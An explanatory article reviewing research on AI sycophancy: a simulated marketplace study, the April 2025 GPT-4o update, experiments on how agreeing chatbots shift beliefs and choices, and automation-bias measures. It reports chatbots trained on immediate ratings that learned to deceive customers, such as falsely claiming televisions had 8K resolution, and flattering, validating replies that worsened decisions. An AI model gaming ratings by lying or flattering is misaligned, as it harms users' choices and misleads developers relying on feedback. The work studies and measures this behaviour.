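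A customer in this marketplace needs one thing, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products. Each product has a price and eight other features. The chatbot sees the full table of features, but the customer has to ask about them. After the conversation, she buys one product or nothing, and her "true utility" is:

- 0 if she buys nothing;
- −1 if she buys something that lacks what she needs;
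- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

So if she pays $1,600 when a $1,000 television would have done, her utility is 0.625.

The training used only language models. Llama-3.1-70B replaced the human raters, judging which conversation in each pair was better. The chatbots were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 of these comparisons.

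When the simulated raters chose straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that lacked what they needed. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues call the general pattern "positive illusion", meaning that the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones.

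These figures come from a training method in which the chatbot keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. With another method, which learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, satisfaction was almost as high, at 0.95, but utility fell only to −0.51.

To see why this happens, let b(s) be the probability that the customer gives to state s of the world after the conversation, and p(s) the probability that someone the chatbot had not influenced would give it. Let U(s) be the utility of her purchase in that state. Simplifying the paper's definitions,

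value in foresight = Σ b(s) U(s)

value in hindsight = Σ p(s) U(s)

Suppose the chatbot has made her 95% sure that the cheapest television has 8K, which she requires. The purchase is worth 1 to her if the television has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. When she rates the conversation, she therefore expects a value of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, even if the television doesn't have 8K and the purchase is actually worth −1. A chatbot can raise the value she expects by helping her choose better or by changing b, her estimate of the probability that the television has 8K. When no product on the list meets her requirement, changing b is the only way to make a purchase look good.

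To fix this, Liang and colleagues delay the rating. A language model simulates what the customer would do and what would happen next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K, and the rater sees this before choosing between conversations. The simulation may contain mistakes, but what the chatbot tells the customer can't affect them, so misleading her doesn't improve its rating. With this hindsight training, Llama-2-7B reached an average utility of 0.18 and an average satisfaction of 0.41. When Llama-2-7B ran the simulations itself, less accurately, utility was still 0.12.

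Hindsight also has to reach far enough. Liang and colleagues show that if raters see only the first N steps after the starting one, the estimated difference between two assistants can be wrong by up to

γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the best and worst results possible in one step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. This hardly matters for a television, because the buyer can check the resolution on the day it arrives. For a shop, with monthly steps and γ = 0.9, up to 90% of what is at stake could still depend on later months after the first month. That limit falls to 28% after a year and about 2% after three years.

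### The same chatbots with real people

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants could ask about the feature they needed or the price, and they read answers the model had generated in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, which the study used to measure regret.

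| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings that participants gave before the outcome were nearly the same for the two chatbots. The difference has a Cohen's d of about 0.05, which is well within chance for groups of 100, while the difference in true utility has a d of about 0.8. A company that chose between these chatbots based on customer ratings at the end of the conversation would be choosing roughly at random.

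Liang and colleagues found that people's immediate ratings correlated with their true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but found no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings. Goodhart's law would predict this, since a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Immediate ratings may be quite informative about an assistant whose developer has never trained on them.

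The later rating is better, but it still doesn't provide the missing comparison. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the chatbot had wrongly discouraged from buying a suitable product had no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to the assistants people use now. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B are small, older models, and their training here rewarded only the simulated customers' preferences. Companies combine many reward signals, including some for accuracy, which would have penalised the lie about 8K resolution. But the same incentive applies to models of any size, because a rater who cannot yet see the outcome will reward whatever raises her hopes. Anyone with the table of features could also have caught the lie, so the experiment is strong evidence that user ratings can miss harm, but much weaker evidence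 that a careful fact-check would.

General benchmarks showed only slight signs of the harm. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at spotting invented facts fell from 0.57 to 0.50 on the question-answering part of the HaluEval test. On TrustLLM, its average score on invented facts went from 0.44 to 0.43, and a measure of how far its answers shift with the user's stated preferences rose from 0.685 to 0.700. Someone who saw only the TrustLLM figures would hardly have guessed that such training could leave buyers so much worse off.

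### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, ratings from real users contributed to a similar failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

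OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Test | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
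| Small A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of the launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but had not made this work part of the launch process. Some expert testers worried about the model's tone and style, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. OpenAI trusted its good numbers over the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

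The A/B test came closest to measuring an effect. Such a test gives different versions of a model to different groups of users, normally at random, so it compares two assistants among real users. But this one didn't measure the right outcome, because people can give more thumbs-up to a more flattering assistant, and use it more, while making worse decisions.

The update also brought user ratings into training, through a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. It changed the model's use of memory and fresher data as well. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately, but its early diagnosis was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, the company wrote that it had "focused too much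 on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

OpenAI's own account, written within days, describes how the model behaved but doesn't measure whether anyone's decisions got worse. User feedback was of some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release. These changes might well have stopped this update. But a sycophancy test still grades the model's answers, and long-term satisfaction is still a rating, so neither would detect the harm to a user who is content with a bad decision.

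### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Ratings depend on what users are asked as well as when they are asked. In an experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026 and described by Lee, 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and worked out their thoughts in more depth. A company would therefore pick the validating chatbot if it asked users "Did you enjoy this?" and the challenging one if it asked "Did you learn anything?" The default model had much the same effects as the validating one.

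People can feel that they have learned something when they haven't, though. They may also write at length after a chatbot contradicts them simply to defend themselves. Hall and Hart did not measure whether people made better decisions about their relationships, and each person had only one conversation.

Enjoyment is also a poor guide to influence. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* notes that validation makes a conversation pleasant, but one-sided facts do most to shift attitudes. A developer who removed the praise and kept the one-sided facts would therefore probably reduce enjoyment without much changing the effect on attitudes. Trust doesn't help users recognize this influence, since participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues had more confidence in the AI that affirmed them, as the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported.

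Using outside raters instead of users doesn't remove the preference for agreement. According to Lee, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that people judging answers, and models trained to predict people's choices, more often chose answers that matched the user's stated opinion. Both sometimes preferred a persuasively written flattering answer to a correct one.

### What better grading can repair

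Graders can score a whole conversation instead of one answer at a time, and can take into account what they know about the user. The grade is then g(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, c), where c is the context. With enough turns, graders catch emergent behaviour this way. They can also catch much compositional behaviour, because a grader who reads thirty slanted replies has a fair chance of noticing that they all lean the same way. If c includes what each person has already heard, the grader can also see that the three advantages suit the man and not the woman.

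None of this requires live users. Ibrahim and colleagues count an automated test as interactive if its simulated user responds and adapts realistically, and a study with human participants as static if it looks only at single turns. Lee describes a test of this general kind by De la Rosa and Madisetti, who ran 1,280 conversations between eight models and simulated users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8%. Because the users were simulated, the experiment could not measure whether real people's delusions would weaken.

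Even with more turns of context, the judge knows only what the user has disclosed. The woman never mentioned her friend's failed shop because, without the phone call, she didn't know how slowly the customers had come. A judge could read every conversation and still not learn that the assistant had replaced that call. So the judge still lacks the comparison, and also lacks the outcome unless somebody waits for it. Hindsight simulation predicts the outcome instead, which is easier to do for a television than for a shop.

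A human or AI judge could try to predict the effect on the user from the transcript, and the predictions might be good. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that once experiments on people have linked a model's behaviour to its effect on them, researchers can turn the behaviour into an inexpensive static test. The test's score for a transcript is then a proxy for the effect on people. The marketplace experiment suggests that a proxy may become less accurate once a model is trained on it, since immediate ratings tracked utility for one version of Llama-3-8B but not for the version trained on those ratings. If a developer trains the next assistant to do well on the proxy, someone has to run experiments on people again.

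## Does an agreeing assistant change what people believe and choose?

In experiments on belief change, researchers usually start by asking people which way they lean on a question and how sure they are. The researchers then randomly assign each person an assistant or no assistant, and afterwards ask the same questions again or record what the person chooses.

Recording each person's initial leaning matters because an agreeing assistant pushes people who lean different ways in opposite directions. Suppose 100 people who lean towards opening a shop rate the plan 70 out of 100 on average, and 100 who lean against it rate it 30. After talking to an assistant that agrees with everyone, the two groups might rate it 76 and 24. The average over all 200 people would still be 50, but the gap between the groups would have grown from 40 points to 52.

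Asking the same people twice is not enough without a control group. People who first answer 95 or 5 out of 100 will probably answer closer to the middle the second time, so even an assistant that has no effect would seem to make people more moderate. Random assignment solves this because the shift is about the same in every group.

### What to compare the assistant with

The choice of comparison group decides which question an experiment answers. Comparing a sycophantic assistant with a critical one shows how much the assistant's stance matters. Comparing a default assistant (an ordinary model with no special instructions about agreeing) with a neutral one shows what the agreement in current products does. Comparing a default assistant with no assistant shows whether people are better off asking it. These are different effects, because an ordinary assistant brings information as well as agreement:

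default − no AI = (default − neutral) + (neutral − no AI)

Suppose people get 60% of questions right alone, 75% with a neutral assistant and 70% with the default one. The agreement costs them 5 points, and the assistant still helps them by 10. One research team could truthfully report that sycophancy makes people less accurate, and another that AI advice makes them more accurate. In the same way,

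sycophantic − critical = (sycophantic − neutral) + (neutral − critical)

and a team that measures only the left-hand side can't tell how much of the difference comes from the criticism.

Neutral assistants are hard to make, which is one reason experiments often lack them. Cheng and colleagues had none in their experiments, and report that supposedly neutral replies often came across as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* created neutral replies by having GPT-4o respond without any instruction about stance, then calling the model again to remove any remaining validating language. This provides a useful baseline, but few people talk to an assistant like that.

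### Approval against disapproval

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants approve of what their users do. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts: requests for personal advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements describing harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on some work. Their measure, the action endorsement rate, ignores responses that don't explicitly take a side:

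responses affirming the action / (responses affirming it + responses not affirming it)

The headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. The gap was 48 points on the advice requests, where people affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time; 51 points on the Reddit posts, where people affirmed none because the community had judged every author to be in the wrong; and 47 points on the harmful acts.

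The 47% rate covers only the harmful acts on which a model took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 acts, so it explicitly approved of about a tenth of them. But the measure leaves out cases where an assistant helps with an act without commenting on it, and the user may well take that help as approval.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested the effects of approval. In two, participants imagined being the person in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. The community had judged that person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their imagined actions, then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. In the other experiment, participants discussed a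 real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved.

| Effect of approval compared with disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7 | Imagined dilemma, varying tone (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, varying stated source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
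| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

In the live chats, participants rated their own rightness at about 4.2 on average with the disapproving chatbot and 5.2 with the approving one. In an exploratory analysis of the letters they wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. Participants also trusted the approving assistant more and were more inclined to use it again.

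Cheng and colleagues tried two changes that might have weakened the effect. People's judgments did not differ significantly between a warm tone and a cool, machine-like one. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI rather than a human, but it influenced them just as much.

Explicit warnings are not much more effective. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". Some participants saw a banner above the chat throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered moral trust in the chatbot (d = −0.18) but had no significant effect on how right people felt (d = −0.08, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to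 0.03) or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 would be worth having, and the confidence interval for feeling in the right includes improvements of that size. But even the largest improvement in the interval is small compared with the live-chat effect that Cheng and colleagues found on this measure. That effect was about 0.6 standard deviations, judging by the width of their confidence interval, so the warning would remove at most about a third of it.

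It is harder to say how much of the effect is harm. In the imagined dilemmas, the Reddit verdict provides an outside standard, and approval moved people away from it. Nobody judged the real conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous ones, so some participants had presumably done nothing wrong. A chatbot that disapproved of them anyway may have talked them into a needless apology. The live-chat experiment shows that people adopt a chatbot's verdict on their own conduct, but it had no neutral group or no-AI control, so it can't show whether approval, disapproval or both made their judgment worse.

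### The same kind of conflict with a neutral assistant

One experiment on conflicts did compare a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. It appears in a footnote to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Cheng, Cinoo Lee and others. The team had found that people who used a sycophantic assistant for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives, and suspected that the assistant had turned them against their friends. They tested this in a separate experiment on single conversations with 1,099 people, registering the plan before collecting data. The sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did.

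This fits poorly with Cheng and colleagues' explanation of their result, which was that approval makes people focus more on themselves. They had found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If that omission were enough to change how people see a conflict, it should have reduced perspective-taking in the larger experiment.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more, for example by deciding that nobody was at fault. The footnote also gives no effect sizes, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the most natural reading is that part of the large difference in the live chats came from the disapproving chatbot.

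In another of the paper's experiments, 592 people described a personal situation, named someone they would normally ask for advice, and then had one conversation about the situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). They also expected that it would take more effort to make the person they had named understand (d = 0.18). These are small effects on expectations, and the experiment didn't check whether participants later talked to that person. But they suggest the same kind of harm as in the shop case, where the woman never rang her friend.

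### Political attitudes

In the first experiment of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, 1,083 Americans rated how far they supported gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and gave both ratings again. According to PsyPost, one group talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one to a chatbot instructed to question it, and one to GPT-4o with no instructions, while the control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. This control lies between a neutral assistant and no assistant, because a conversation about pets takes the same time and also involves talking to an AI, but provides neither agreement nor information about guns.

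*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain, while the disagreeable chatbot made them 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Without a control group, the experiment would have shown only a 4.96-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots. Readers would probably have attributed all of it to sycophancy, even though almost half came from the chatbot that disagreed.

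GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly increase how extreme people's views were, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted that it would. This version is the closest to what people use at home, so its result matters more for judging ordinary assistants than the larger effects in the groups on either side of it. A second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, on the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

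The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated the effect of facts from that of praise. Some chatbots gave facts supporting or opposing the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed. Iyer reports that when both kinds of chatbot supplied facts, attitudes became more extreme with the sycophantic one than with the disagreeable one. When neither supplied facts, there was no difference, so agreement without evidence had little effect, at least on these topics.

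*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a similar result on a less familiar subject, ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. In a preregistered experiment, participants saw search results that favoured or opposed the system, in a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting resisted both.

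Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, on milder questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions: the default, two with different degrees of sycophancy, and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. The versions behaved differently in a separate test. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic 8.7%.

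Yet people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The only clear difference was that their confidence was more likely to fall after a discussion with the objective version than with the default.

This null result is weak evidence that agreement is harmless. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily miss an effect of the size that Rathje and colleagues found. Counting how often people changed their minds also doesn't show the direction of the change. A group in which ten people became more extreme would have the same count as one in which ten became more moderate. Because the questions have no right answer, nobody can tell whether the people who lost confidence were better calibrated afterwards.

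### Thirty decisions with and without AI

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compares using a default assistant with deciding alone, in a study of 1,510 Americans and 30 tasks. None of the experiments described so far makes this comparison, and neither does the number-rule experiment by Batista and Griffiths. Conlon and Schwardmann took the tasks from an earlier collection by other economists, so they could not pick only those that suited their argument. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between a savings account and a stock fund, or how much tax somebody owed. Real money depended on the decision in 24 of the tasks.

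Each participant did ten tasks, and each task went through the same steps:

1. The participant read the description, answered two questions to show that they had understood it, and said which of two directions they were leaning in.
2. The experimenters randomly assigned them to no conversation, a conversation with a default assistant, or a conversation with a more sycophantic one.
3. In the conversation groups, an opening message told the assistant about the task and the participant's leaning. Participants could edit this message before sending it. They then talked to the assistant for between two and a half and four minutes.
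4. The participant made a final decision and said how certain they were about it.

The assistant was GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, instructed to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to "help them feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. Each participant did some tasks under each condition, so differences between people could not explain the results.

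To check that the default assistant was sycophantic, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the possible decisions and had a language model mark which ones came up in each conversation. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the participant's leaning. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic version, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

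Their measure of influence is the gap between people who leaned up (towards giving more, investing more and so on) and people who leaned down. They estimated

choice = α + β₀ U + β₁ T U + β₂ T D + error

where U is 1 for people leaning up, D is 1 for people leaning down, and T is 1 for people who talked to the assistant. Choices are in standard deviations of the control group's choices on the same task. Without a conversation, the gap is β₀. A conversation changes it by β₁ − β₂, which is positive if the assistant pushes the two groups apart.

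The default assistant narrowed the gap between the choices of people leaning up and people leaning down from 1.03 standard deviations to about 0.81. It lowered the first group's choices by 0.113 and raised the second group's by 0.103. The estimates showed a narrower gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only widening close to statistical significance was in a task about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

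With the more sycophantic assistant, the gap shrank by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. So agreement pulled people towards their leanings, but even this assistant did not leave them more divided than people who decided alone.

Few experts expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. Of these, 84.7% correctly predicted that the assistant would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that, if it was, it would push the two groups apart. Only six predicted both that a sycophantic assistant would bring the groups together and that more sycophancy would weaken that effect.

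### Did the decisions get better?

A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, and choices on most of the tasks could be judged only by the participant's own values. But seven of the 30 tasks had a right answer, and on those, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller with the default assistant than without one. This gain is modest, but it is the most direct evidence in these experiments about whether a default assistant makes judgment better or worse.

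Conlon and Schwardmann also count rising certainty as a sign that people learned something. Certainty rose by 0.14 standard deviations on the tasks with right answers and 0.12 on the others. This argument is much weaker, because agreement can make people surer without informing them. In their data, the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty more than the default one did but reduced errors less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. An evaluation of calibration should look for this combination.

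The size of the main effect also depends on how one treats the three tasks with only two options. In those tasks, an uncertain person can only stay or switch, so almost any disturbance will shrink the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann also ran a version of the analysis that replaces the choices in these tasks with people's certainty about them. With adjustments for differences between people and tasks, this shrank the overall effect from about −0.21 to −0.13, which was still clearly below zero.

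They also tested several alternative explanations for the result. One was that obvious flattery makes people suspicious, so they reconsider. In that case, more sycophancy should have shrunk the gap further, but it did the opposite. Another was that the conversation confused people and made their choices more random, but random choices would not be more accurate.

Extra thinking time is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in the control group went straight to their decision, while everyone else spent about three minutes on the problem first. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated longer, and that what the assistant said predicted the size of the effect. This shows that content matters, but time could still account for part of the benefit. A control group that thought about the problem for three minutes without an assistant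 would have shown whether it did.

### Why the results differ

Sorted by what each team compared, the findings conflict less than their titles suggest.

| Experiment | Assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Approving | Disapproving | People felt more in the right and less willing to repair |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people | Sycophantic | Neutral | No more blame, no less perspective-taking |
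| *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* | Validating | Chat about pets | Slightly more extreme and more certain |
| The same | Default | Chat about pets | No significant rise in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | No AI | Choices moved away from leanings |
| The same | More sycophantic | No AI | No significant change |

The choice of comparison group is the best-tested explanation, because two of the teams each varied it within a single experiment. Both found that adding agreement moves people towards their existing view. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, replacing the default assistant with a more sycophantic one widened the gap by about 0.18 standard deviations, which is the kind of effect their experts expected. The experts were wrong about the effect of giving an ordinary assistant to people who would otherwise have decided alone.

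The comparison group also helps explain why users seem to like sycophancy in some studies and not in others. People apparently dislike contradiction but don't want more agreement than default assistants already give them. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approval above disapproval. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the default. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study rated the default about as highly as the two sycophantic versions, and found all three more respectful and satisfying than the objective version.

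The papers also differ in how much agreement they call "sycophantic". Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did, so in their setting it was close to a default assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic version was far more one-sided than any of the 54 other models they tried. Ordinary assistants may therefore agree too much about personal conflicts but not about tax. None of these studies compared using an ordinary assistant with using no assistant in a real conflict.

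Some of the difference may come from the subject matter. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a right answer, which is evidence against the idea that assistants help with arithmetic but do harm on moral questions. But their moral tasks involved strangers and small payments, and participants never had to judge something they had already done to somebody they knew.

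How much information the answer contains probably matters too. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, the share of arguments on the user's side predicted the effect on choices better than agreement or flattery did. People who had misunderstood the task at first, and so had more to learn, moved further from their leanings (0.36 standard deviations versus 0.19), although this difference could be due to chance. Rathje and colleagues' third experiment is stronger evidence, because they assigned the facts at random.

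An assistant has less to offer in a personal conflict than on a tax question, because it can look up a tax rate but hears only the user's side of a quarrel. It could still ask what the other person might say, but a sycophantic assistant seldom does. If this is right, the same level of agreement should do more damage wherever the user is the only source of facts. None of these experiments directly varied whether the assistant had another source.

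Stated intentions and real choices may also differ. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would apologise, which is easy to say, while most of the choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's study affected participants' pay. The letters are closer to an act than the ratings are, but nobody sent them. Neither team measured both an intention and the matching act, so we can't tell from their results whether a half-point drop in willingness to repair means fewer apologies.

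Emotional stake is the least tested explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects when someone's identity or self-respect is involved. But Rathje and colleagues' default chatbot did not significantly polarise people even about guns, so strong feelings alone are not enough. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants usually had a few dollars at stake. Neither team studied a decision as serious as leaving a job or a marriage.

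## How is automation bias measured, and can the measures see agreement?

Psychologists studied excessive trust in machines long before chatbots existed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits Mosier and Skitka with introducing the concept of automation bias and traces it to aviation. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, autopilots did not end crashes, partly because imperfect guidance made people complacent and worsened their decisions. Researchers later found the same problem in medicine and the armed forces. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a review of that work by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explains the bias as a matter of attention. People skip their own checks most when they have a lot else to think about.

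Automation bias research has a standard experiment and several formulas for how far advice changes a decision, and researchers now apply them to language models. But the main formulas depend on what people do when the advice differs from their own answer, so they measure almost nothing when an assistant agrees with a mistaken user.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggested rating was wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. The least experienced radiologists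 gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Comparing people's accuracy when an AI is right with their accuracy when it is wrong can overstate the harm, because real systems tend to make mistakes on difficult cases. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study with 2,760 decisions, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Some of that 50-point gap may come from images that are difficult for both radiologists and the AI. To find out how much, we would need to know how often radiologists get the same images right on their own.

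An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the AI.

In those cases there was no wrong suggestion to follow, so nobody could count how often the readers followed it. The harm showed up only because the same readers had also worked without the AI. An assistant that repeats its user's mistake causes much the same kind of error. Suppose the woman with the shop forgets about tax and tells the assistant that her savings will last eighteen months, and it replies that eighteen months is a comfortable margin. It has failed to flag a mistake that she might have caught by going over the figures again.

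### Answer, advice, answer

Most studies of reliance use some version of the judge-advisor design, in which the "judge" is the person who has to decide:

1. The judge gives an initial answer.
2. The judge sees the advice.
3. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as before.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) used it with 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. Each participant decided whether each of 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance was good enough to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. They then saw one of four kinds of automated feedback on the translation and decided again. Conlon and Schwardmann's conversation groups went through the same steps.

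Researchers need an initial answer to see what the advice changed, but asking for one may change what people do. People who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice. They may also think harder than they would outside the study, which would make them better at spotting bad advice. The third step also gives them a second look at the problem, so they may correct a mistake without any help from the advice.

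*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians, bears on the first two worries. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and others saw it afterwards. Compared with clinicians using conventional resources, the first group scored 9.9 points higher on diagnosis and the second group 6.8 points higher. The difference of about 3 points between the AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.22). So committing to an answer first probably doesn't change average performance much, though it could still change how people respond when the AI is wrong.

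Researchers can also collect the two answers in separate sessions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. By then few of them would have felt bound by their first answers. This adds noise, because the same expert may well give a different estimate on a different day.

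### What the formulas count

The simplest measure is the switch rate:

switch rate = answers changed after the advice / all answers

The switch rate, the share of decisions people change after seeing advice, doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. In Ki and colleagues' study, explicit feedback, such as a written assessment of the translation, made people change their decisions more often than implicit feedback, such as the text translated back into English. It also led to more changes from right to wrong. A related measure, the agreement rate, is the share of final answers that match the advice. With a sycophantic assistant, this rate will be high even if the user ignores the advice, because the assistant has copied the user's answer.

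For answers that are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Say the woman estimates that her shop needs 40 customers a day to break even. The assistant says 60, and she settles on 50. Her weight of advice is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 40 and 1 if she had moved all the way to 60. Rosbach and colleagues cite work suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is rational when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but that people's weight is typically only about 0.3. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a weight of 1 could reflect good judgment or a serious mistake.

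Schemmer and colleagues took correctness into account with two "appropriate reliance" ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of errors that people correct when the advice is right:

starts wrong, advice right, ends right / starts wrong, advice right

Relative self-reliance is the share of right answers that people keep when the advice is wrong:

starts right, advice wrong, ends right / starts right, advice wrong

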